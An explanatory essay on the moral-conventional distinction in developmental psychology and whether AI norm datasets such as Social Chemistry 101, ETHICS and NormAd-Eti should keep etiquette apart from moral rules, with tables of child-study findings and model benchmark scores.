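# Should AI norm datasets mix etiquette with morality? The moral-conventional distinction as a guide

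## The moral-conventional distinction and the choice facing dataset builders

The moral-conventional distinction is the claim that people treat rules about harm, justice and rights as different in kind from rules that rest on local agreement. Psychologists have argued over it since the 1970s, mostly with evidence from children. Norm datasets are collections of situations or rules with judgments attached, which developers use to train or test AI systems. Some of them mix moral rules with etiquette, such as rules about table manners, greetings and dress, so dataset builders now face the same question of whether the two differ in kind.

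A norm dataset might contain one rule against hitting another child and another against wearing pajamas to school. On an ordinary school day, a system that has learned both rules should advise against both acts. But if the school announced a pajama day, or the pupil moved to a school with no dress code, most people would say the pajamas were fine. Few would say the same about hitting if the school announced a hitting day. To handle the two rules as people do, a system therefore has to learn both that the acts are wrong here and what would make each stop being wrong. Builders disagree about whether a dataset should include that second kind of information and in what form.

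### What a norm dataset contains

A norm dataset consists of items, judgments about them, and the annotators who make those judgments. An item can be a rule, an action, or a short description of a situation. A judgment is a verdict on an item, such as "it's wrong" or a number on a scale. Annotators are often crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online.

For *Social Chemistry 101*, Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) gave workers one-sentence situations, more than half of them titles of Reddit posts, and asked for one to five rules of thumb that each situation brought to mind. Each rule had to include an action and a judgment of it, and workers were to write as though teaching a five-year-old the basics of acceptable conduct. The paper's examples include "It is rude to run a blender at 5am" and "It is unacceptable to injure a person". Forbes and colleagues limit their claims to English-speaking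 cultures in North America.

Builders also choose which verdicts an annotator can give. *NormBank* (2023) has annotators mark behaviour in a setting as expected, okay or unexpected, with no ethical verdict. *TrustGPT* (2023) merges "it's wrong" and "it's rude" into a single "it's bad".

Developers use norm datasets to train models to match the recorded verdicts and to test how often models agree with the annotators. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) did both, training a model called Delphi on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments and testing it on examples it had not seen. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) used a norm dataset only for testing, comparing language models with people on 400 rules, each labelled by 50 annotators.

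In both uses, the model's score depends on matching the verdict. If the verdicts record only good and bad, the score does not measure whether the model distinguishes a dress code, which a school can suspend, from hitting, which a school cannot make acceptable.

### From Piaget to Turiel

For much of the twentieth century, the leading psychologists of moral development held that young children do not distinguish moral rules from conventions. Jean Piaget gave the classic account in *The Moral Judgment of the Child* (1932). He argued that rules first reach a small child as commands from adults. Some have a rational basis and others are only a matter of usage, but at first they all arrive with the same "sheer authority". Adults tell a child not to lie and to take a bath before bed, and the child can see the reason for neither. Piaget thought that children group such commands with the facts of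 nature, and that until the age of seven or eight they believe the sun stays away at night partly because it is not allowed out. At this stage, he thought, children take doing right to mean obeying adults. In his account, they come to hold rules as their own and to weigh other people's intentions only by cooperating with equals.

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg kept the outline of this account but extended it over many more years of development. *The Child as a Moral Philosopher* (Kohlberg, 1968) reports on 75 boys whom he and his colleagues had followed for 12 years. They gave the boys hypothetical dilemmas and sorted their reasoning into six stages on three levels. Children of about four to ten are mostly at the lowest level, where "good" and "bad" mean whatever brings reward or punishment, or whatever powerful people command. At the middle level, people value the expectations of their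 family, group or nation for their own sake. Kohlberg called this level "conventional", by which he meant a way of reasoning about morality, not a type of rule. Only people at the top level judge by principles they consider valid independently of any group's authority.

In Kohlberg's scheme, people come to see that an act is wrong whoever permits it only in late adolescence or adulthood, and some never do. For example, a boy named Richard, asked at 16 about the mercy killing of a patient in pain, said that God puts life into everybody and that killing destroys something sacred. Kohlberg scored this answer at the fourth stage because the value of life still depended on God's authority, and he added that Richard would presumably kill if God commanded it.

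Elliot Turiel was Kohlberg's student and worked for years within his scheme. In *SRCD Oral History Interview*, a 2010 interview for the Society for Research in Child Development, Turiel told his own former student Melanie Killen how he came to doubt it. He said that some college students in the long-running studies had begun to claim that all morality is relative, and the coding system placed them at stage two, with eleven- and twelve-year-olds. That made little sense to him, because the undergraduates he taught sounded relativistic but were also highly moralistic about war and civil rights. To follow up, he asked participants about conventions separately from moral issues. The youngest, who were ten, already regarded conventions as arbitrary and changeable, but did not think of moral issues that way.

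Social domain theory, which grew out of this work, holds that moral and conventional thinking develop separately, starting in early childhood. In *Social Interactions and the Development of Social Concepts in Pre-School Children*, Nucci and Turiel (1976) classed manners, dress codes and forms of address as convention, and physical and psychological harm, trust and the value of life as morality. They objected that Piaget and Kohlberg had treated convention as an inadequate form of morality that children grow out of. In Turiel's view, adults still have conventions and understand them better than children do.

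The two accounts suggest different datasets, though the inference from children to machines is loose. If human learners begin with one undifferentiated set of rules and sort them later, a single list might be a reasonable starting point for a system. If even small children distinguish moral rules from conventional ones, a single list leaves out something they already know.

### The moral/conventional task

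To make his case, Turiel needed a test that a small child could take, and he drew on philosophy to design it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* traces one idea behind the test to R. M. Hare, who argued that moral judgments must be universalizable, and another to Alan Gewirth, who held that nobody can escape a moral obligation by pointing to the practices of an institution. Turiel turned each idea into a question for children. Psychologists call the test the moral/conventional task.

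The experimenter begins with a brief story about a transgression familiar from the child's daily life, such as a girl hitting another girl or a boy coming to school in his pajamas. The experimenter then asks whether that was OK. Stich (2024) writes in *The Cognitive Science of Moral Judgment and the Tower of Babel Problem* that the question avoids the word "moral", so the child's answer does not depend on understanding the term.

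If the child says the act was wrong, the experimenter asks whether it would still be wrong if those in charge permitted it (authority independence) and whether it would be wrong in other places and at other times (generality). Social domain theorists call the answers criterion judgments, because they use them to classify the transgression. Finally, the experimenter asks why the act is wrong and sorts the child's reason, or justification, by whether it appeals to harm, justice and rights or to such things as custom, authority, punishment and the smooth running of the group.

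Here are the answers that social domain theory predicts for the two example rules. Most children in the early studies gave the same answers.

| Question | Hitting another child | Wearing pajamas to school |
|---|---|---|
| Was that OK? | No | No |
| Would it be OK if the teacher said there was no rule against it? | No | Yes |
| Would it be OK in another country, or when your grandparents were young? | No | Yes |
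| Why is it wrong? | The other child gets hurt | There is a rule, and people expect school clothes |
| Classification | Moral | Conventional |

*Moral Development and Education* reproduces an interview with a four-year-old girl that shows how the questions work on real events. She had just seen a boy hit another child too hard, and had also seen some children being noisy. She said there was a rule about each. Her answers differed only when the interviewer asked her to imagine that the rule was gone. She said hitting hard would still not be all right, "because he could get hurt and start to cry", but noise would be, "because there is no rule". Asking a child or an annotator only whether a rule exists would have missed the distinction.

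The full task takes several questions per item, but shorter versions exist. In their preschool interviews, Nucci and Turiel scored an act as moral if the child thought it wrong with or without a rule, and as conventional if the child thought it wrong only while a rule was in effect. In the longer version, authority independence and generality can vary separately, which gives four combinations, but the classification has names for only two. It has no category for the answer that an act is wrong here whatever the teacher permits, yet acceptable in another country.

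Researchers also disagree somewhat about whether seriousness belongs in the pattern. In *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007) include it in the view they test, which holds that moral violations are typically more serious than conventional ones, as well as authority independent and general. Stich later stressed that social domain theorists do not use seriousness to classify violations. He cites studies in which participants judged some conventional offences, such as wearing pajamas to school, more serious than some moral ones, such as stealing a pencil. Social domain theorists also leave judgments about punishment out of the classification, reasoning that every breach of a rule, moral or conventional, is by definition punishable.

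A dataset that rates actions from very bad to very good measures something close to seriousness. Wearing pajamas to school could score worse than stealing a pencil, and no one could tell from the scores alone that a head teacher can cancel the rule against pajamas but not the rule against stealing. A builder who wants a system to learn this difference has to record it some other way.

### Two senses of "moral"

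The philosopher William Frankena distinguished two senses of "moral" that are easy to confuse in arguments about datasets. In the first, the opposite of "moral" is "immoral", and calling a judgment moral praises it as correct or justified. In the second, the opposite is "non-moral", and calling a judgment moral only classifies it, as one might classify another judgment as legal, aesthetic or prudential. A man who believes that he must answer an insult with a beating, whatever the law permits and whatever country he is in, is making a moral judgment in the second sense, though most people would also call it immoral.

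The dispute over the moral-conventional distinction is about which judgments are moral and which are non-moral. The task sorts judgments by kind and cannot show that any of them is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that writers in Turiel's tradition sometimes forget this. They find evidence that people treat a judgment as moral, then write as if the judgment were correct. A dataset builder could make the same mistake. A "moral" tag would show how annotators regard a rule, not that the rule is right. A "convention" tag would not mean that the rule is silly or that breaking it does no damage.

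The ambiguity is also a reason to be cautious about asking annotators directly whether a rule is moral. Some would think the question was what kind of rule it is, and others whether it is a good one. Turiel observed that people use the labels "morality" and "convention" inconsistently, sometimes interchangeably, which is partly why his task uses indirect questions.

Turiel's indirect questions rely on two contestable criteria for moral judgment, universalizability and independence of institutions. Philosophers spent decades proposing definitions of moral judgment and agreed on almost nothing. Both of these criteria had critics, and Turiel adopted them without settling the argument. His task clearly shows that people respond differently to different rules. It is much less certain whether the pattern he calls "moral" is typical of moral judgments in general or only of judgments about the simple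 offences that children know.

### Separate, pool, or label features

Builders have three ways to respond.

One option is to keep morals and conventions in separate collections, or to give each rule a domain label such as "moral" or "social convention", so that a system learns them as different kinds of rules.

Another option is to put morals, etiquette and other conventions on one scale of judgment, in a "pooled corpus", so that the system can learn everyday conduct as a whole.

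The remaining option is to tag each rule for properties such as authority independence, generality and harm, without assigning it to an overall category.

In a pooled corpus, the rules against hitting and wearing pajamas might both carry the verdict "it's bad", perhaps with different scores. Domain labels would add the tag "moral" to the hitting rule and "social convention" to the pajama rule. Feature labels would give each rule roughly the entries in its column of the table above, except the bottom row. The rule against an act that is wrong here even if the teacher permits it, but acceptable abroad, would fit easily into feature labels but awkwardly into domain labels.

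All three options are viable, and *Social Chemistry 101* combines elements of each. Forbes and colleagues put all their rules in one corpus, had workers mark whether each rule concerned morality, a social norm or some other kind of advice, and collected separate tags for attributes such as legality and cultural pressure. Researchers who study the inner workings of language models face the same choice. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026), which covers 14 models, keeps moral and etiquette phrases in separate groups.

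## The case for separating, from experiments with children

The oldest argument for keeping moral rules and conventions apart comes from studies of how children learn them. Social domain theorists hold that children learn the two from different experiences and can distinguish them before they start school.

Larry Nucci, Turiel's co-author on the preschool interviews, explains the theory in *Social Domain Theory* on MoralEdK12, a website for teachers. He writes that hitting someone without provocation has "intrinsic effects", because it hurts whether or not anyone has made a rule about it. Calling a college teacher by her first name instead of "professor" has no such effect, and one form of address is better than the other only because people have agreed on it. Nucci adds that these agreements still matter because they let members of a group predict one another's behavior.

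In *Origins and Development of Morality*, Killen and Smetana take their definition of morality mainly from philosophers in the tradition of Kant. They add that a moral person must be ready to go against the group when its norms conflict with fairness and justice.

### Watching preschoolers break rules

If the theory is right, a child who witnesses moral and conventional transgressions should see different things happen in each case. Nucci and Turiel looked for this difference among children aged three to five in ten preschools around Santa Cruz, California. Two investigators visited each school for two 90-minute sessions. One described every transgression into a tape recorder and noted on a checklist how other people responded. The other interviewed a child who had seen it.

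Afterwards, a judge who did not know the hypothesis classified each event from the descriptions. Events that injured someone, deprived someone of a possession or broke a promise counted as moral. Events that disturbed the order of the school, such as making a mess or jumping rope indoors, counted as conventional.

The children mostly agreed with the adults' classification. In a preliminary report on 98 events at the first four schools, the judge and the child agreed on 43 of the 46 events for which a child was interviewed. *Social Interactions and the Development of Social Concepts in Preschool Children* (Nucci and Turiel, 1978) reports somewhat lower agreement, 83%, for the full study. The children had just seen these real events, so the result depends less on their understanding of an invented story than most results from the moral/conventional task do.

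The checklist showed how differently people responded to the two kinds of event. These figures come from the first four schools.

| After the transgression | Moral events | Conventional events |
|---|---|---|
| A child responded | 82.5% | 8% |
| Only an adult responded | 17.5% | 92% |
| What adults mostly did | Spoke of the victim's loss or feelings (85%) | Ordered or requested proper behaviour (71%) |
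| Average intensity of the adult response | 1.42 | 1.45 |

The children who responded to moral transgressions were almost always the victims. About two thirds of them responded emotionally, for example by crying or shouting commands, and a third responded physically, for example by hitting back. Children hardly ever objected when another child broke a convention, and in three of the four cases where one did, the child was copying an adult.

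The last row of the table shows that teachers responded about as intensely to conventional violations as to moral ones. This counts against the simpler explanation that children learn which rules are moral from how angry adults get. One teacher told a boy who had drawn on something with a crayon that he would be cleaning it up with Ajax after school, and called his behaviour "ridiculous". Nucci and Turiel concluded that children could not be using intensity to tell the two kinds of rule apart, which left the content of the responses as the possible cue.

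Some of these figures are not robust. Teachers at one of the four schools, a Montessori preschool, did not respond to any moral transgressions, and the 85% rests on fewer than twenty adult responses. Nucci and Turiel had predicted that other children would respond to moral transgressions more often than adults would. They did in the first four schools, but in the full study children and adults responded equally often. Throughout the study, though, adults started almost all the responses to broken conventions, and they responded differently to broken conventions than to moral transgressions.

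### How early the distinction appears

In *Capturing the Complexity of Moral Development and Education*, Nucci and Turiel cite their preschool study and Weston and Turiel (1980) as evidence that children as young as four distinguish morality from convention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Smetana (1981) and Nucci and Nucci (1982) among the studies that found the expected criterion judgments in participants from toddlers to adults. Researchers in this period chose items they considered clear cases. Their moral items included unprovoked hitting, stealing and destroying someone's property, and their conventional items included chewing gum in class and talking without raising a hand.

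Later studies tested younger children and followed them over time. *Developmental Changes and Individual Differences in Young Children's Moral Judgments* (Smetana, Rote and colleagues, 2012) tested 70 American children, aged two and a half to four, three times in a year. At the first session, the children already distinguished hypothetical moral transgressions from conventional ones on every criterion. Dahl and Srinivasan write in *Moral Development* (2026) that, on current evidence, three- and four-year-olds typically say hitting would be wrong in a place with no rule against it, even if adults had given permission. Across decades of research, children have reliably judged the two kinds of transgression differently, but the difference is moderate in size and larger in older children.

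Children may still be forming the distinction between morality and convention at two and a half. *The codevelopment of moral and conventional normative stances* describes a study in which researchers in Munich showed 93 children puppets that harmed someone, destroyed property or sorted objects the wrong way, and repeated the procedure a year later. At two and a half, children who judged the moral transgressions harshly tended to judge the conventional ones harshly too, with a correlation of .78. By three and a half, the correlation had fallen to .30.

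This result partly supports both sides. The falling correlation looks like the gradual separation that Piaget and Kohlberg described, though it happens years earlier than they expected. Very young children may also just give the same answer to every question, which would produce a high correlation. In support of social domain theory, children who protested at moral transgressions at two and a half tended to do so again a year later, while their protests at conventional ones were much less stable. But early judgments about conventions also predicted later judgments about morals, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the two develop separately.

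Other results suggest that the line between morality and convention is less sharp than the clear cases imply. Rottman and Young's *Mechanisms of Moral Development* cites two such studies. In one, by Marie Tisak and Turiel himself (1988), first- and second-graders said that wearing pajamas to school was wrong whatever an authority said. In the other, by Rhodes and Chalik (2013), children aged three to nine did not regard hurting someone's feelings as intrinsically wrong when the victim belonged to another group.

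Whether children think a rule can be changed also depends on who is changing it. In *Children's Understanding of Social Rules and Social Status*, Nobes and Pawson (2003) found that children considered it almost as illegitimate for a child to alter an adult's rule as for someone to alter a moral rule. An annotator asked only "Could this rule be changed?" might therefore say no to a dress code because a pupil cannot change it, or yes because a head teacher can.

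A more basic worry is that the moral transgressions in these studies may simply be more serious than the conventional ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a 2002 conference paper by Elizabeth Fitton and Ann Dowker, who matched moral and conventional transgressions for how serious they seemed. The children then no longer distinguished the two by whether the wrongness depended on a rule, and they gave similar justifications for both. If that result is general, much of what domain theorists call a difference in kind could be a difference in degree, which a pooled corpus with a single scale would capture. One conference paper is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion, but any study using pairs like hitting and wearing pajamas ought to check whether the two transgressions seem equally serious.

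### From a victim's pain to a prohibition

Turiel is a constructivist, meaning he thinks children build their moral ideas by reasoning about their own experience. Nucci and Turiel complain that critics mistake them for nativists, who think some moral knowledge is inborn, because they find the moral-conventional distinction in such young children. They reply that children have a great deal of social experience in their first few years. For example, Dahl and Srinivasan report that by their second birthday most children sometimes try to comfort a person in distress, and that families strongly disapprove when toddlers hit people.

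Turiel illustrated the reasoning with an incident in a nursery school. A child who wants a swing pushes another child off it and hits him. In Turiel's view, a child who sees this does not need to be told that it is wrong or to know of a rule against it. She sees that the victim is in pain and knows from her own experience that pain is unpleasant. She considers why the other child did it and whether that was a good enough reason. Then she compares what happened with what would have happened without the pushing and hitting. She judges that it would have been better for the victim to be unharmed, and infers that people ought not to hit each other.

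This reasoning doesn't depend on any rule or authority, so if an experimenter then says that the teacher allows hitting, the child should still say that hitting is wrong. The same comparison is little help to her with pajamas, since nobody is obviously better off when a classmate comes in ordinary clothes. For conventions, she has to learn what people around her expect. In Turiel's account, children learn this by taking part in family and school life, where adults point out the rules.

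The preschool observations fit this account but cannot confirm it. Victims cried, but adults also told the offenders that they had hurt someone, so the children may have learned from what the adults said. Two experiments that Rottman and Young describe give better evidence, because the experimenters controlled what the children found out.

Smetana (1985) told preschoolers about actions they had never heard of. The children judged an action immoral when it made somebody cry and they saw a picture of the crying victim, but tended not to when it broke a rule without upsetting anyone. Since the actions were new to them, the children could not have been repeating what their parents had said about those actions.

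Zelazo, Helwig and Lau (1996) told young children about an unusual animal that felt pain when petted and another that felt pleasure when hit. The children judged that petting the first was wrong and that hitting the second was permissible. They based their judgments on how the action affected the animal, even where this conflicted with what they knew about petting and hitting in general.

Neither experiment explains why a victim's pain should lead a child to a prohibition, and critics think Turiel's account leaves this out. The Stanford Encyclopedia asks how the child knows which motives are good enough, and why she prefers that a stranger be unharmed. The final step is also a problem, because "It would be better if he were not hurt" does not entail "people ought not to hit". It would be better if it did not rain on a school picnic, but nobody has a duty to prevent the rain. The child must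 be adding another premise, and Turiel does not explain where she gets it.

Other theorists have tried to fill the gap. Shaun Nichols thinks that children learn the prohibition from other people and that their emotional response to suffering makes it seem independent of authority. Edward Royzman and colleagues suggest that humans are born with a prohibition on harming others. Rottman and Young also favour inborn sensitivities, which they think culture adjusts. They object that children grow up to condemn things that leave no crying victim, such as disloyalty or breaking a religious taboo, and must have learned about those in some other way.

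These disagreements matter less to a dataset builder than to a psychologist. Turiel, Nichols and Royzman all give a victim's suffering a special role in how people come to regard hitting as wrong regardless of the rules. Rottman and Young's objection is more relevant, because it suggests that suffering accounts for only some of the rules people treat as moral.

### When a breach of convention also hurts someone

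Many ordinary transgressions do not fit neatly into either domain. Nucci's example is pushing into a queue for movie tickets. Lining up is a convention, and not a universal one. But where people do line up, the queue is how they share access fairly, so someone who pushes in unfairly takes another person's turn.

Domain theorists hold that people understand morality and convention separately and apply both to the same situation, so they explain such cases without adding a category. According to MoralEdK12, the person's age and which aspect of the act seems most important both influence the result. Adolescents, for instance, often see conventions as arbitrary standards imposed by adults, so they may give the conventional side less weight.

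Judgments can change a lot with age when the harm is less obvious. In interviews, Nucci and Turiel described a child who is short of money for an outing and sees another bus passenger drop a ten-dollar bill without noticing. Eight-year-olds generally thought the case was simple. Asked whether the finder would have a right to keep the money, one girl said, "No, because it's someone else's $10 bill". A 14-year-old boy said the finder had "every right" to it because the money was "in nowhere land".

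More than half of the 14-year-olds thought there was a right to keep the money, but most of the oldest participants, aged 16 and 17, again thought there was not. Nucci and Turiel suggest that the 14-year-olds confused a moral right with a matter of personal choice, which domain theorists treat as a separate domain. When the passenger had a disability, nearly all participants said the money should go back. The same act could therefore look like theft or a personal decision, depending on the participant's age and on who had lost the money.

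Eating meat raises a similar difficulty. *Reasoning to Justify Eating Animals Varies With Age*, a recent study in this tradition, treats it as both a moral issue, because it affects animal welfare, and a conventional one, because most people do it. In an earlier study of vegetarian children by Hussar and Harris (2010), cited by Rottman and Young, the children thought that eating meat was wrong because of what happens to animals, but did not think it was wrong for everyone. Their justification was moral, yet domain theorists expect moral judgments to apply to everyone.

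One way to analyse a mixed case is to ask whether the harm would remain if the convention changed. Royzman, Landy and Goodwin (2014) distinguish harms that depend on existing norms from harms that do not. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, torturing a puppy would hurt it even if everyone in the community approved, whereas wearing pajamas to school would upset no one if everyone thought it was fine. *Social Chemistry 101* describes running a blender at 5am as "rude", which sounds like etiquette, but the noise wakes the neighbours whatever the local customs are. A dataset builder who classified every rule containing the word "rude" as convention would therefore misclassify this one.

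Mixed cases also make the theory harder to test, because a theorist can explain almost any unexpected answer by saying that the act had elements of both domains. To avoid this, researchers have to say before the experiment which acts are mixed and how they expect people to weigh the elements. Social domain theory supports distinguishing moral from conventional considerations in a dataset, but not forcing every rule into one of two collections. A rule against jumping the queue, for example, should be able to carry both labels.

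### Autism and psychopathy

If children learn the distinction by noticing and caring about other people's distress, those who have trouble with either might not learn it, so researchers have studied two such groups.

Autistic children often struggle to work out what other people believe or intend. But the Stanford Encyclopedia lists several studies, including Blair (1996), in which children with developmental disorders, including autism, showed the usual pattern of answers. This suggests that a child can make the moral-conventional distinction without being especially good at understanding other minds. The two abilities do seem to be related in children without a diagnosis. *Reciprocal Associations Between Young Children's Developing Moral Judgments and Theory of Mind* (Smetana, Jambon and colleagues, 2012) found that preschoolers who more firmly judged moral transgressions wrong regardless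 of authority had a more mature understanding of other minds six months later.

Psychopathy seemed to provide the opposite case. People with this diagnosis usually reason normally and know the rules, but they show no guilt or remorse when they break them. The psychologist James Blair (1995) gave a version of the moral/conventional task, using schoolyard transgressions, to ten psychopathic offenders and ten other offenders, all charged with murder or manslaughter. The other offenders answered much as ordinary adults do, but the psychopathic offenders treated moral and conventional transgressions alike.

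*Psychopaths and blame* reports that psychopaths tended to say every transgression was wrong, no matter who permitted it. A lack of empathy, which is a common explanation, does not fully account for this error. If the only difference were that a victim's suffering gave psychopaths no reason to object to hitting, they should have made the opposite error and said that hitting was acceptable once the teacher allowed it. Prisoners might say that every transgression is wrong because they want to look reformed.

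Philosophers nevertheless relied heavily on the findings from these ten men. Neil Levy, for example, argued that psychopaths see all offences as merely conventional and should not be held morally responsible for what they do.

Aharoni and colleagues (2012) repeated the test with 109 offenders. They asked about authority independence and used fixed answer choices, which were intended to reduce strategic responding. Total psychopathy score did not predict performance, and they concluded that there was too little evidence to infer that psychopathic individuals cannot know what is morally wrong. The question is not fully settled, because Blair had found a similar deficit in children with psychopathic tendencies in 1997. But the larger study deserves more weight than the original, and without the original result, research on psychopathy adds little to the case for two kinds of rule.

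### From children to datasets

The argument for separating moral rules from conventional ones in a dataset starts from two claims about children. The first is that they learn that hitting is wrong partly from what it does to victims, but learn the dress code from what adults expect. The second is that they extend the two rules differently, condemning an unfamiliar act if it makes someone cry but accepting pajamas where no rule forbids them. The label "wrong" records neither difference, so according to this argument, a system trained on such labels needs to be told which rules are moral and which are conventional.

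Nucci recommends something similar for schools, which he calls "domain appropriate" education. A teacher works out whether an issue is moral or conventional before building a lesson on it. A dress code would be a poor topic for a lesson about morality, and stealing to help a person in need would be a poor topic for one about convention. However, Nucci and Turiel blame the disappointing record of moral education partly on researchers who applied developmental findings to classrooms too soon, and applying those findings to machines is a much larger extrapolation.

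The child studies support the claims about evidence and about new cases reasonably well, at least for simple offences. They do not establish that a learner needs to be told which rules are moral and which are conventional. The preschoolers in Smetana's experiment worked out whether unfamiliar actions were moral or conventional from seeing that someone was crying, without being told.

A builder could therefore label each norm as moral or conventional for a system, or give it the kind of evidence the children had, such as a description of who gets hurt and what people say when the rule is lifted. Language models may already have been trained on many such descriptions before they are trained on a norm dataset. Experiments with children cannot show whether the models learned the distinction from them.

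## The case for separating, from the needs of datasets

Dataset builders have practical reasons to keep etiquette apart from morality that don't depend on studies of children. The simplest is that conventions vary by place and people can change them by agreement, so a judgment about etiquette is incomplete without a location and a date.

### Place and date

*NORMAD* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2025) takes its examples from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational website. In Egypt, a dinner guest should leave a little food on the plate as a sign of abundance, so clearing it is a mistake. In many American homes, a clean plate is a compliment to the cook. A dataset that stores one verdict on "finishing everything on your plate" will be wrong in one country or the other. *Social Chemistry 101*'s rule against injuring people does not have this problem.

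Builders cannot rely on a language model to fill in the missing location. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) reached the conclusion in its title by comparing models' answers with data from the Global Study of Everyday Norms. The relevant place can also be much smaller than a country, such as a single group conversation. *LoSoNA* (2026) uses 38 scenarios to test whether models adapt to the norms of a particular conversation. With ordinary prompts, most models scored below 37%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 47.4%. Prompts that explicitly drew attention to norms raised Claude Fable 5's score to 81.6% but did not help every model.

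Dates matter because a school can drop its dress code overnight. In *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026) argue that AI agents need to consider human norms when they plan, and that earlier work on such planning ignored changes in norms.

Moral verdicts also change, which complicates the argument. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, point out that many Americans once accepted slavery. Some moral tests already specify a place and a date. MMLU, a widely used exam for language models, includes questions about whether a character did something clearly wrong by ordinary moral standards in the United States in 2020. Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models*, object that translations of the test keep this wording, so a model tested in French still has to answer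 by American standards.

But a date on a dress code records when pupils had to follow it, while a date on a verdict that slavery is acceptable records when people held a belief that most people now think was false all along. A system that treats both as expired rules will classify slavery as having been acceptable in the past.

### What one score can hide

Suppose a test has 60 etiquette items and 40 moral items. The table shows invented results for two systems, one of which was tested again after more training.

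| Invented system | Etiquette items correct | Moral items correct | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 57 of 60 (95%) | 28 of 40 (70%) | 85% |
| B | 45 of 60 (75%) | 40 of 40 (100%) | 85% |
| A after more training | 60 of 60 (100%) | 26 of 40 (65%) | 86% |

Systems A and B have the same overall score, but twelve of A's fifteen errors are moral and none of B's are. Most people would rather take advice from B. The last row is more worrying. A's overall score went up while its moral judgment got worse, so a developer who watched only the overall score would have continued with the same approach.

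The effect grows with the share of etiquette in the test. Questions about manners come up far more often in everyday life than questions about assault, so a corpus drawn from it will probably be weighted toward etiquette unless its builders correct for that.

This argument supports tagging each item as moral or conventional, but it doesn't require two separate datasets. An evaluator can report two scores using the tags alone. Evaluators who instead kept one score and counted moral errors more heavily would still need the tags to identify those errors.

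### Health advice and religious rules

Talat and colleagues raised a related objection to Delphi, the model that Jiang and colleagues trained on crowdsourced judgments. Its training corpus, Commonsense Norm Bank, combines several earlier datasets. Talat and colleagues argue that many of the supposedly moral judgments in the corpus were not moral judgments, and they illustrate this with two of Delphi's answers. Delphi answered "It's bad" to "Drinking soy milk if I'm allergic to soy" and "you shouldn't" to "Drinking coffee if you're Mormon".

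The first answer is sensible health advice, but someone with an allergy who drinks soy milk has done nothing unethical. The second presumably reflects a religious prohibition that binds members of one church. Both examples are model outputs, so they are only indirect evidence about the corpus, but they show that a user could not tell from Delphi's wording whether an act was unhealthy, forbidden by a religion, or morally wrong.

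Part of the trouble is that "should" is ambiguous. Talat and colleagues note that "should I do my homework?" can be about what the speaker wants, what would serve the speaker's goals, or what the rules require. They say only the last could count as an ethical question. An annotator who sees the sentence alone has to guess which meaning is intended.

The soy milk example is also awkward for builders who want to separate etiquette from morality. It is not etiquette, so a builder with only two categories might label it moral. Turiel's criterion judgments would not prevent this, because most people would say that drinking the soy milk is a bad idea even if an authority permits it, and just as bad in another country, as they would for a moral violation. Only the justification differs, since drinking it harms oneself and nobody else. A builder who separates therefore needs at least one more category,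 for prudence, and probably another for religious rules.

### ETHICS and its treatment of manners

The best-known attempt to build a test around moral theory is ETHICS, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020). It has more than 130,000 items in five parts: justice, duties (deontology), virtues, well-being (utilitarianism) and commonsense morality. The paper reports a score for each part, so readers can see when a model does well on one and badly on another, which an average alone would conceal.

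Each part gives the model a different task. In the justice part, the model judges whether a justification is reasonable. For example, losing one's job is a reasonable ground for deserving a government check, but wanting a boat is not. In the virtue part, the model picks the trait a character displays. In the well-being part, it ranks two experiences by how pleasant they are, such as looking out from a roof on a clear day and on a cloudy one. The commonsense part is closest to an ordinary norm dataset, with short first-person accounts labeled wrong or not wrong.

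Hendrycks and colleagues wanted clear-cut cases that people would agree on. Annotators in India agreed with 93.9% of the commonsense labels, which suggests that these items depend less on location than table manners do. But the agreement is partly due to selection, since the researchers meant to leave out items that people dispute.

ETHICS has no rule that excludes manners. "Polite" and "rude" appear among the traits in the virtue part, and the commonsense part labels talking loudly in a crowded movie theater "Morally Wrong". Clausen and colleagues say some ETHICS examples resemble social etiquette, personal preference or plain common sense more than moral judgment. They blame the method, which left crowd workers to turn philosophical theories into test items.

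The movie theater item may not be a mistake, because the talking, like the blender at 5am, spoils something for other people. A domain theorist would call it mixed, but the label doesn't show that. ETHICS separates moral theories from one another but leaves item writers to draw the line between morals and manners.

Later users have blurred the partition further. *EALM* (2023) merged the five parts into a single set of questions and answers, on the grounds that a unified format is closer to everyday conversation. Commonsense Norm Bank also absorbed ETHICS. In *ProMoral-Bench* (2026), which uses a dataset based on ETHICS, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 both described their task as judging what is socially acceptable, a description that fits an etiquette test at least as well. *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese counterpart, keeps the same five categories. A rule about manners would most naturally fall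 in the commonsense category, which *JETHICS* says follows no particular theory.

### NormAd-Eti, a dataset of etiquette alone

Rao and colleagues separated the two more cleanly by building a dataset with no moral part. NormAd-Eti has 2,633 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries, covering eating, visiting, gift-giving and basic manners. They took the norms from the etiquette pages of the Cultural Atlas and had GPT-4 write stories in which a character follows a norm, breaks it, or does something the norm doesn't apply to. The stories do not name the country. In the Egyptian example, Michael finishes every bite at a friend's dinner party to show how much he enjoyed it, and the correct answer is that this was not acceptable.

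A model judges each story given either the specific rule, the country plus a general value such as respect for the host's effort, or the country alone. GPT-4 was among the best models Rao and colleagues tested. Singh, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant*, repeated the test with newer models on a corrected version of 2,615 stories.

| | Rule given | Value and country given | Country only |
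|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (Rao and colleagues) | 88% | 62% | 51% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (Singh and colleagues) | 90% | 63% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Singh and colleagues) | 93% | 72% | 65% |
| People (Rao and colleagues) | 96% | 92% | Not tested |

The human figures come from small samples. Two graduate students were given the rule and judged 480 stories, and three students from each of India, China and South Korea judged 12 stories about their own country. In the original study, the stronger models did better on English-speaking countries than on African and Islamic ones. They did worst on gifts, where the norms can specify the number and color of the presents.

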